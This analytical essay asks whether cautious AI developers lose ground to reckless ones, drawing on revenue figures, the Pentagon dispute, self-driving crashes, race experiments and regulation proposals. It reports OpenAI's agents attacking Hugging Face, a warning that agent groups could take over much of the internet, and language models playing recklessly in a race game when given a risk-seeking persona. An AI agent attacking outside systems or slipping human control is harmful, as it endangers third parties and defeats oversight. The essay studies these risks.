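| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | $4.6 billion | $117.6 billion from share sales, November 2026 | $8.95 billion spent in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | About $13 billion | $122 billion, March 2026 | About 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 |
| Google | C (2.01) | $403 billion (all of Alphabet) | Mostly its own profits | $91 billion of capital spending in 2025 (all of Alphabet) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | $201 billion | Mostly its own profits | $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 |
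| xAI | F (0.65) | About $0.1 billion in the third quarter | $75 billion from the listing of its owner, SpaceX, June 2026 | Leases capacity to Anthropic for up to $3.1 billion a month |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their annual results. OpenAI announced its own funding and computing power, but the revenue figures for OpenAI and xAI come from press reports. The last column is only a rough guide, because the companies disclose different things. SpaceX will spend much of its $75 billion on rockets and satellites.

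Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their wealth is little evidence of whether haste in AI is profitable. Among the other three companies, OpenAI had nearly three times as much revenue as Anthropic in 2025, and xAI, which had the worst grade, had the least. Three companies can be ranked in only six orders, so even a perfect match between the rankings for caution and revenue would occur by chance one time in six.

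Changes over time are a little more informative. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back its first Claude model. In 2024, OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $3.7 billion, almost ten times Anthropic's $386 million. A year later, it was less than three times Anthropic's. The early release apparently gave OpenAI a large revenue advantage, as Leong would expect, but most of the relative advantage disappeared within about three years.

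The sample also leaves out the most informative companies. The Future of Life Institute chose mainly companies with models near the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026, which would have excluded a developer whose caution had left it two years behind, or one that had ruined itself through recklessness. The five companies can therefore show that some caution is compatible with staying near the front, but not how much caution would have pushed a company out.

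The grades also don't show whether the caution or the money came first. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists and chips, which Anthropic can afford more easily than Mistral, so some of the better grades may be a result of wealth.

Anthropic, which has the best grade of these five companies, is also financing xAI, which has the worst. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power, under terms that extend into 2029. At full capacity, this comes to about $37 billion a year. In return, Anthropic gets to use chips on which xAI could have trained its own models.

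### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic is the hardest case for Leong's claim. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion that August, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic valued at $183 billion after $13 billion fundraise led by ICONIQ* (2025). The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that it passed $47 billion in May 2026 and reached $81 billion on 31 October. The run rate doubled about every three months until May, and has since grown at a pace that would double it in about seven months.

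Investors were eager too. According to Anthropic (2026), its November share sale raised about $93.5 billion. Early reports, such as NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026), gave a lower figure because the banks that ran the sale had not yet used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the final total and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

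Anthropic had plenty of cash before that. Zvi points out that by the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its precautions may have cost it money, but it could still pay for chips.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's view that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can understand and control. Caution may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff. Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic that month. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Some of them presumably cared about safety,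 though shares in a fast-growing company are also attractive.

Customers' behaviour fits Amodei's view only in part. By September 2026, existing customers were spending about $900 on Claude for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, so they clearly liked the product. But The Business Times attributes the growth particularly to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and programmers can value an agent that follows instructions without caring how the company guards against biological weapons. Business Today reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025 and that many large ones had no long-term contract. Growth slowed when Claude compared poorly with rival models in the third quarter of 2026, so a reputation for care evidently did not make up for a weaker model.

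Anthropic still grew while it kept Mythos, its strongest model, off general sale from February to June 2026. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion was 47 per cent higher than in the second quarter, which implies about $11.5 billion for the second quarter and $4.8 billion for the first. Revenue therefore more than doubled between the first and second quarters. It might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but Anthropic could evidently afford to withhold it.

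Critics argue that Anthropic grew because it raced as hard as everyone else. It had abandoned its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. Business Today notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though Amodei had called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities. Anthropic also had its own security incidents, which were serious enough that it paused some training. Zvi thinks its share prospectus plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

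Anthropic's voting structure limits how far new shareholders can push the company to hurry. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. But the founders face financial pressure too. Business Today expected each of them to keep shares worth more than $18 billion.

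Both explanations fit most of the evidence, and both count against a strong version of Leong's claim, because a developer that took somewhat more care than its rivals gathered resources at least as quickly. But if the critics are right, the difference in care was small, and we can learn little from Anthropic's success about what would happen to a company that gave up much more to be careful.

### What the Pentagon dispute cost

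The clearest case of Anthropic losing business over a refusal began in February 2026. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Amodei had refused to back down over the possible use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic lost its contract, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

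Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but ruled that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company that builds restrictions into its model might block work the military considered necessary.

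The ruling affects more than the lost contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to check their work for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. A software company that sells to the Pentagon may decide it is simpler to use another model throughout. The decision could also affect other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants, so companies considering such restrictions now know they may lose business over them.

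Anthropic said the government's retaliation would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. It earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A loss of, say, $3 billion over that period would have reduced its revenue by about 8 per cent. That would be substantial, but its revenue was more than doubling each quarter when the dispute began. The dispute also attracted users to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, though nobody knows how many of those users stayed or paid.

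One company refused to remove a limit and a rival took the contract, which is how Leong's mechanism is supposed to work. So far the effect has been too small to change which company grows faster. It could matter more if the government became a much larger customer, or if it also punished companies for such refusals by restricting their access to chips or electricity.

The limits were also narrower than they may sound. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a person made the final decision.

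### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of the most direct failures of precautions by an AI developer, so it is a good test of whether developers lose resources when they cause accidents. Investigations followed, and OpenAI paused some of its training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's customers do not seem to have left. Its annualised revenue, as reported in the press, kept rising in the months after the attack, and Zvi attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter partly to how impressive GPT-6 Astra was. A business that used OpenAI's models to answer customers' emails lost nothing when the agents harmed Hugging Face, so staying made commercial sense.

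OpenAI's largest cost may have been a delay in raising money. It had planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, but Altman said it had postponed the sale to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. Anthropic reached the market first and raised $117.6 billion. The postponement could cost OpenAI far more than the pauses in training did if investors lose enthusiasm before it sells its shares, but otherwise it will have lost little except time. Altman's explanation may be incomplete, since The Business Times reports that the shares of chipmakers and cloud companies had been under pressure for other reasons.

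These penalties, such as a delay of a few weeks, are much milder than those in the race model by Han and colleagues, in which a developer that has an accident loses everything it has earned.

The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged or affirmed users' thoughts of self-harm before their suicides. Enough verdicts against the companies could make carelessness more expensive. But families have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, and the companies can keep selling it while the courts decide.

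### Self-driving cars

Serious accidents had much larger consequences for two developers of self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person meant to supervise the car had been watching a video. Arizona suspended Uber's tests about a week later, and federal investigators later criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber sold its self-driving business to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

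In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise had not clearly told officials that the car had dragged her, so the state was punishing concealment as well as the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

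Alphabet's Waymo kept expanding. By February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 rides a week, and it raised $16 billion that month. It has also had failures, including a software recall in December 2025 over cars that drove past stopped school buses, but none comparable to the accidents that damaged Uber and Cruise.

Waymo's advantage was probably more than luck. Shortly after Herzberg's death, *The New York Times* reported that Waymo's test cars in California had averaged about 5,600 miles between interventions by the human driver, while Uber was struggling to reach 13 in Arizona. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but that would hardly explain a 400-fold gap.

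Accidents were only part of the reason Uber sold its self-driving programme. The programme lost a great deal of money, and the pandemic had reduced demand for rides by the time of the sale. Uber also kept some of the benefits of the technology, since it received a stake in Aurora and by 2025 was offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta. Alphabet could pay for years of testing out of its advertising profits, but a careful company with less patient owners might not have survived them.

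The injuries were easy to connect to the cars. Each accident had an identifiable victim, cameras had recorded it, and investigators could establish within weeks what each vehicle had done. But when an AI agent steals data or a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the harm may go unnoticed, or several companies and users may share the blame.

Cruise also needed a permit to operate, so California could stop its driverless cars without waiting for a lawsuit. The company had no other large market ready to replace San Francisco, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model in many countries at once, most of which do not require a licence. Cruise's liability was also clearer, because its cars had no driver who could be blamed instead.

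Tesla's experience suggests that permits and human drivers greatly affect how a company fares after a crash. Tesla works in the same industry as Cruise, and its victims have been just as visible. People have died in crashes while using its driver-assistance systems. But Tesla sells these systems on condition that a person supervises the car, so it can blame the driver and has not needed a driverless permit that officials could take away. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019, but the company continued to sell driver assistance.

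American officials can sometimes stop an AI model in a similar way. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The government cited national security for the Fable 5 order, though the model had safeguards and had not caused an accident. Counting the Pentagon's designation, the government twice in 2026 took business away from the developer with the best safety grade for reasons other than carelessness.

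## Whether recklessness is a response to rivals, and what could change it

A company may test its models thoroughly while it is ahead and cut the tests when a rival overtakes it. Ranking companies by how careful they are assumes that this doesn't happen. If it does, Leong's claim would be more about companies that are behind in the race than about a particular kind of developer, and the remedy would be to reduce what those companies gain by hurrying.

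Under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only while it believes it has a significant lead, so its caution depends partly on its position relative to rivals. Its conduct in 2026 only partly fits that pattern. It held Mythos back while it was ahead and released Claude Opus 5.5 after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which both fit, but it later postponed a training run during a close race, which does not.

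Boeing seems to have taken risks because it was behind. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max airliner, which cost lives. Nobody can observe what Boeing would have done if it had been ahead, but researchers can put many people into the same artificial race and watch what they do.

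### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. The payments in each round came from the model by Han and colleagues. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and choosing Unsafe instead of Safe always earned a player 1.4 points more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

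A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their points from the race. Each pair had a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and the winner's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing their points. Losers kept their earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe.

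Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of six gambles, to predict who chose Unsafe. The data supported neither.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after the first round |
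|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

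A rival's last move better predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, which is enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe than others throughout the race. The effect was then less than half as large as in the comparable version of the first analysis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. But this adjustment may remove some real influence, because two players who copy each other will develop a shared habit.

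The result in the study's title, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis (p = 0.113).

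The pattern also seems to reverse after a player's own Unsafe choice. The study's estimates for that case, added together, suggest that players were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and of the rival's moves after their registered predictions had failed, so both effects need confirmation from a new experiment.

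### How far the game can stand for a company

The rules strongly reward a very small lead, whereas AI companies seldom win everything by being slightly ahead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ends with 59 points, including half the prize. Choosing Unsafe once breaks the tie and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and the expected total is about 99 points.

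Losing players also have unusually little reason to be careful, because only winners can suffer a setback. A player who is certain to lose still gets the extra 1.4 points per round for choosing Unsafe, at no risk. But a company in third place can cause an accident and face lawsuits just as easily as the leader. Like the model by Han and colleagues, the game leaves out harm to people outside the race.

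The participants decided alone, had two minutes for each choice and could earn at most £5 in bonuses. A company takes months over such decisions, and its engineers, lawyers and board may disagree. They may catch mistakes that one person would miss, but they may also own shares whose value depends on speed.

Every participant had a rival, so without a comparison group of people who developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show how many of the Unsafe choices competition caused. The researchers also didn't assign leads at random, and players often got ahead by choosing Unsafe. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people respond to a rival's Unsafe choices by choosing Unsafe themselves, but much weaker evidence that falling behind makes them do so.

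### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the same two-player race, each playing against itself. The researchers also gave some models a persona, a sentence in the instructions describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. The table shows how often six of the eight groups chose Unsafe, and how much the most risk-seeking persona raised that figure compared with the most cautious one.

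| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Effect of persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | +50.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | +61.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | +81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | +98.2 points |
| People | 56% | Not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | +62.8 points |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it played differently. A computer program sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them and the two Claude models used almost only two.

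The models also differed in what they responded to. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for the people, the rival's last move was the best predictor of its next one. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. But with a risk-seeking persona, it took more risks when leading, perhaps because its riskier players had already moved to the front.

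The researchers warn that a model can make plausible moves without understanding the game. A small model they tested, which was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a company's managers would behave, but they do show that a model's apparent recklessness may come from one sentence in its instructions.

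### When a laggard gambles

An actor's position relative to its rivals can make it reckless even if it understands the odds perfectly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. The most powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

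Each state values winning at 0, losing at −e and a disaster at −1. The enmity e is between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk and is certain to win if its rival has not reached that level too.

A simplified example shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, then waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7e, so deploying is better when e is above 1/3. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, deploying is better only when e is above 2/3. In the full model a laggard may also catch up, which gives it more reason to wait.

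Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard holds back if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor. The danger then rises if it catches up, because both states may start deploying. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it cuts corners. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely.

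The two states in the model have identical preferences, so if they changed places, the cautious one would become reckless. This is the clearest theoretical support for treating recklessness as a response to position rather than a matter of character, but it depends on the model's assumptions, and Stafford and colleagues do not test it on real states. The model also leaves out governments that think losing is as bad as a disaster.

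Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example with e = 0.3, if deploying the most powerful version before mastering it carries a 21 per cent risk of disaster, neither state ever does so. If research cuts the risk to 16 per cent, both do so at every stage. That first improvement makes matters worse, although further improvements make everyone safer. Reducing enmity never increases the danger, which is why Stafford and colleagues suggest building trust between rivals before trying to widen or narrow the gap between them.

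Habits formed in response to a rival may outlast the rival. Stafford and colleagues recount that the United States pressed on with its atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, although some of its physicists had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan, and later calculations had made the physicists less worried, but the project also kept going because it was already under way.

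### Agreement among the leaders

If developers hurry because their rivals do, a remedy has to apply to the developers that give everyone else a reason to hurry. These are usually the least careful developers and the least likely to accept it voluntarily.

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the essay, two developments had persuaded him that investing in safety was not enough: AI models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take control of much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

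Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders check that they had. His plan has three steps:

- Independent assessors work inside each company with roughly the same access as its own risk analysts. They can publish what they find, although the company may remove sensitive details. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
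- Democratic countries coordinate the standards that their AI companies must meet.
- Governments reach a global agreement that includes China. Amodei himself was sceptical about this step.

Altman and Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed that development should slow down. Homeland Security Newswire doubts that such agreement will last. Biologists restrained themselves after a 1975 conference at Asilomar on the dangers of new DNA techniques, but they were scientific rivals, and commercial rivals rarely do so.

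OpenAI gave a fuller reply hours after Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of its article on the two proposals. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for the next level of capability before moving to it. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing.

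OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate the score differently, which makes their models hard to compare. A company could therefore stay below a capability limit by choosing a calculation that made its model look less capable. OpenAI did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

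OpenAI's researchers also want the whole industry to accept common safety rules, because otherwise careful companies would lose to those that ignore the risks. Leong makes a similar claim, and the same problem weakens any agreement that companies are free to refuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases show that Google was not slowing down with the others, though they do not prove that it skipped any tests.

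A developer can also ignore the agreement completely. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, the documentation mentioned no safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. It also let anyone download the model, which makes the safeguards easy to remove. According to the article, v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but DeepSeek's apparent negligence could strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too.

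An agreement among the leaders therefore does not directly bind the least careful developer. It could still make that developer more careful if it is rushing because the leaders are. In the experiment, people were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. If companies behave similarly, restraint by OpenAI and Anthropic would take some pressure off Google. It would not make a developer more careful if that developer saw their restraint as a chance to overtake them.

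Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a bargain in which the laggard promises not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. But when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. It would also require the United States to share technology with China, whereas Amodei wants to restrict what China can get.

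### If the leaders slow down and others do not

Amodei accepts the usual objection to slowing down, that less careful developers could catch up. Qubit reports that he would therefore slow down only as far as America's lead allows. He would protect that lead by refusing to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and by acting against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic had just reported that people linked to Alibaba had used 151 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities.

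How long a lead lasts depends on how often precautions delay the leading developers. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and new precautions delay each generation of their models by two months. If Chinese developers don't slow down, they take the lead in the fifth generation. But if they depend on copying American models, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down, and the American lead will last longer. Export controls could extend it further.

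But controls may also make the laggard more reckless. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, taking away a laggard's technology helps if it becomes too weak to compete. If it remains capable enough to gamble, keeping it behind makes it dangerous, and controls it sees as hostile could also increase enmity. The United States would therefore need to know whether China's developers can build competitive models with the chips they have.

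The objection is weaker when the rivals are all American companies, because one law could slow them all at once. Epoch AI found that the median lead at the top lasts about seven weeks, which suggests that a company waiting 90 days alone would probably lose first place. If every company had to wait, the order might stay much the same.

### Law

By 30 November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make everyone comply. UA.News describes five principles that he wants American federal law to follow:

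| Principle | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release |
| Testing and audits | Submit models to a government agency or licensed auditor, which could lead to a ban on release |
| Embedded assessors | Give outside experts the access of an employee |
| Limits on self-improvement | Keep people involved when AI helps to build its successor |
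| Deliberate pacing | Stop at set levels of capability until the required safeguards are in place |

For the fourth principle, he suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. Regulators could extend the wait, and safety work would be partly exempt. Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days. A company could avoid the wait by hiding its best model from regulators, so the assessors would have to see which models it was using internally.

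Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker. A law would be a better remedy than an agreement because it would require similar precautions from companies that had not chosen them. It could influence both unwise and reckless developers by combining compulsory tests with penalties.

The law's scope is less clear. Amodei wants it to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but in his November essay he leaves the exact threshold to regulators. A reckless newcomer could come close to the frontier before any rules applied if the threshold were too high, while small companies would have to pay for tests designed for their largest competitors if it were too low. An American ban also would not remove copies of models that anyone can download from computers in other countries.

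The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, including foreign companies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual revenue (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is more. A company that expected to gain much more than that by releasing a model early might treat the fine as a business expense. The fines would deter a developer with no staff or customers in Europe even less.

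Six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary and no court will enforce it. A company that would ignore the dangers of its own model can ignore the accord too, just as it could ignore an agreement among the leaders.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about the aims of AI but not about the aims of the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried that the industry will control its regulators. He argues that companies usually gain it slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Companies can still shape the details. After a draft bill promoted by Anthropic leaked in October, one of its main lobbyists promised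 to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

A regulator can also fail the test by binding careful companies more tightly than careless ones. Careful companies report their incidents and give inspectors good records, which makes their faults easier to find. A law that punished only the faults companies disclosed would reward the developers that made the least effort to find them. Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents and putting assessors inside every company it covers.

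### A technology that reckless developers would not want

Leong proposes to change the technology. He hopes for a "wisdom explosion", in which better judgement makes it easier to gain still better judgement, because wise people can tell good advice from bad and know which assumptions to question. People and AI systems would do this together, perhaps in a group of cooperating organisations that share the cost.

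He gives several reasons why this would favour careful developers. Reckless and unwise ones are less likely to want wisdom technology, especially if it means giving up some capability. If they did try to build it, their poor judgement would hold them back, because the people involved would be part of the system. Even if they acquired it, they might not know what to ask. And if they asked the right questions, they might realise from the answers that they had been foolish, and could then delete the dangerous model, hand it to somebody more responsible or become more careful.

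This would reverse the usual problem with technology that spreads. A stolen capability model helps the thief pursue existing goals, whereas advice from a stolen wisdom model might persuade the thief to change them.

Leong also thinks wisdom may not require the largest models, since the wisest people are not always the cleverest. If so, careful developers could build wisdom technology earlier and on models that are easier to control. He admits that the release of OpenAI's o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each one, made this less likely. Wisdom is also harder to train than mathematical skill, because there are fewer problems with known answers. He also accepts that the idea of a wisdom explosion may be incoherent.

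Leong himself says that the least careful developers are the least likely to use wisdom technology. That protects everyone else from their misusing it, but it does not stop them from building dangerous capability models in the meantime. Leong responds that careful actors could use wise AI to persuade the others without manipulating them. This might work on unwise developers, but probably not on reckless ones, who already understand the danger.

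Wisdom may also fail to help a developer that is reckless because of its position. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, both states already calculate their interests correctly. A laggard that asked a wise adviser whether to deploy early could be told yes, at least if the adviser accepted the laggard's view of how bad losing would be. Wise advice would do more good if it helped the two states design an agreement or corrected any exaggerated fear they had of each other. Such advice would work by lowering enmity, but only after at least one side acted on it.

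Wisdom technology is therefore a useful addition to law but a poor substitute for it. Nobody has yet shown that it makes organisations more careful. A first test could be a race experiment in which some teams get an adviser trained for good judgement and others get an equally capable ordinary model. The test would compare how often each group chooses Unsafe when behind.

### How to tell whether a remedy works

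Average testing time can rise even if the least careful developer changes nothing. Suppose four companies test their models for 60, 50, 40 and 5 days before release. Three of them sign an agreement and add 20 days each. The average rises from about 39 days to 54, but the fourth company still tests for 5 days and now has a larger head start. A remedy succeeds only if it changes the fourth company's behaviour too.

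Days of testing are a rough measure, because a company can spend two months on tests it knows its model will pass. Assessors would also need to record which dangers each company looked for, what it found, whether it fixed the faults, and whether it had already used the model to build the next one. They would need the same information from companies that had not volunteered, which probably requires a law.

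The same records could show whether recklessness is a trait or a response to rivals. If it is a response, each company should test less after a rival overtakes it and more after it regains the lead. Differences between companies should persist regardless of who is ahead if recklessness is a trait. According to Transformer, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, so rivals can change a company's priorities. Showing that they also change its caution would require comparing OpenAI's tests before and after.

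Researchers could separate the two explanations better in a lab experiment that gives some players a head start at random and has others develop the technology alone. They could then fine half of the trailing players if they chose Unsafe. If the trailing players who faced no fine took more risks than the leaders, and those who faced one did not, that would support the idea that being behind makes people reckless and that a fine can prevent it. The result might not hold when more than a few pounds are at stake.
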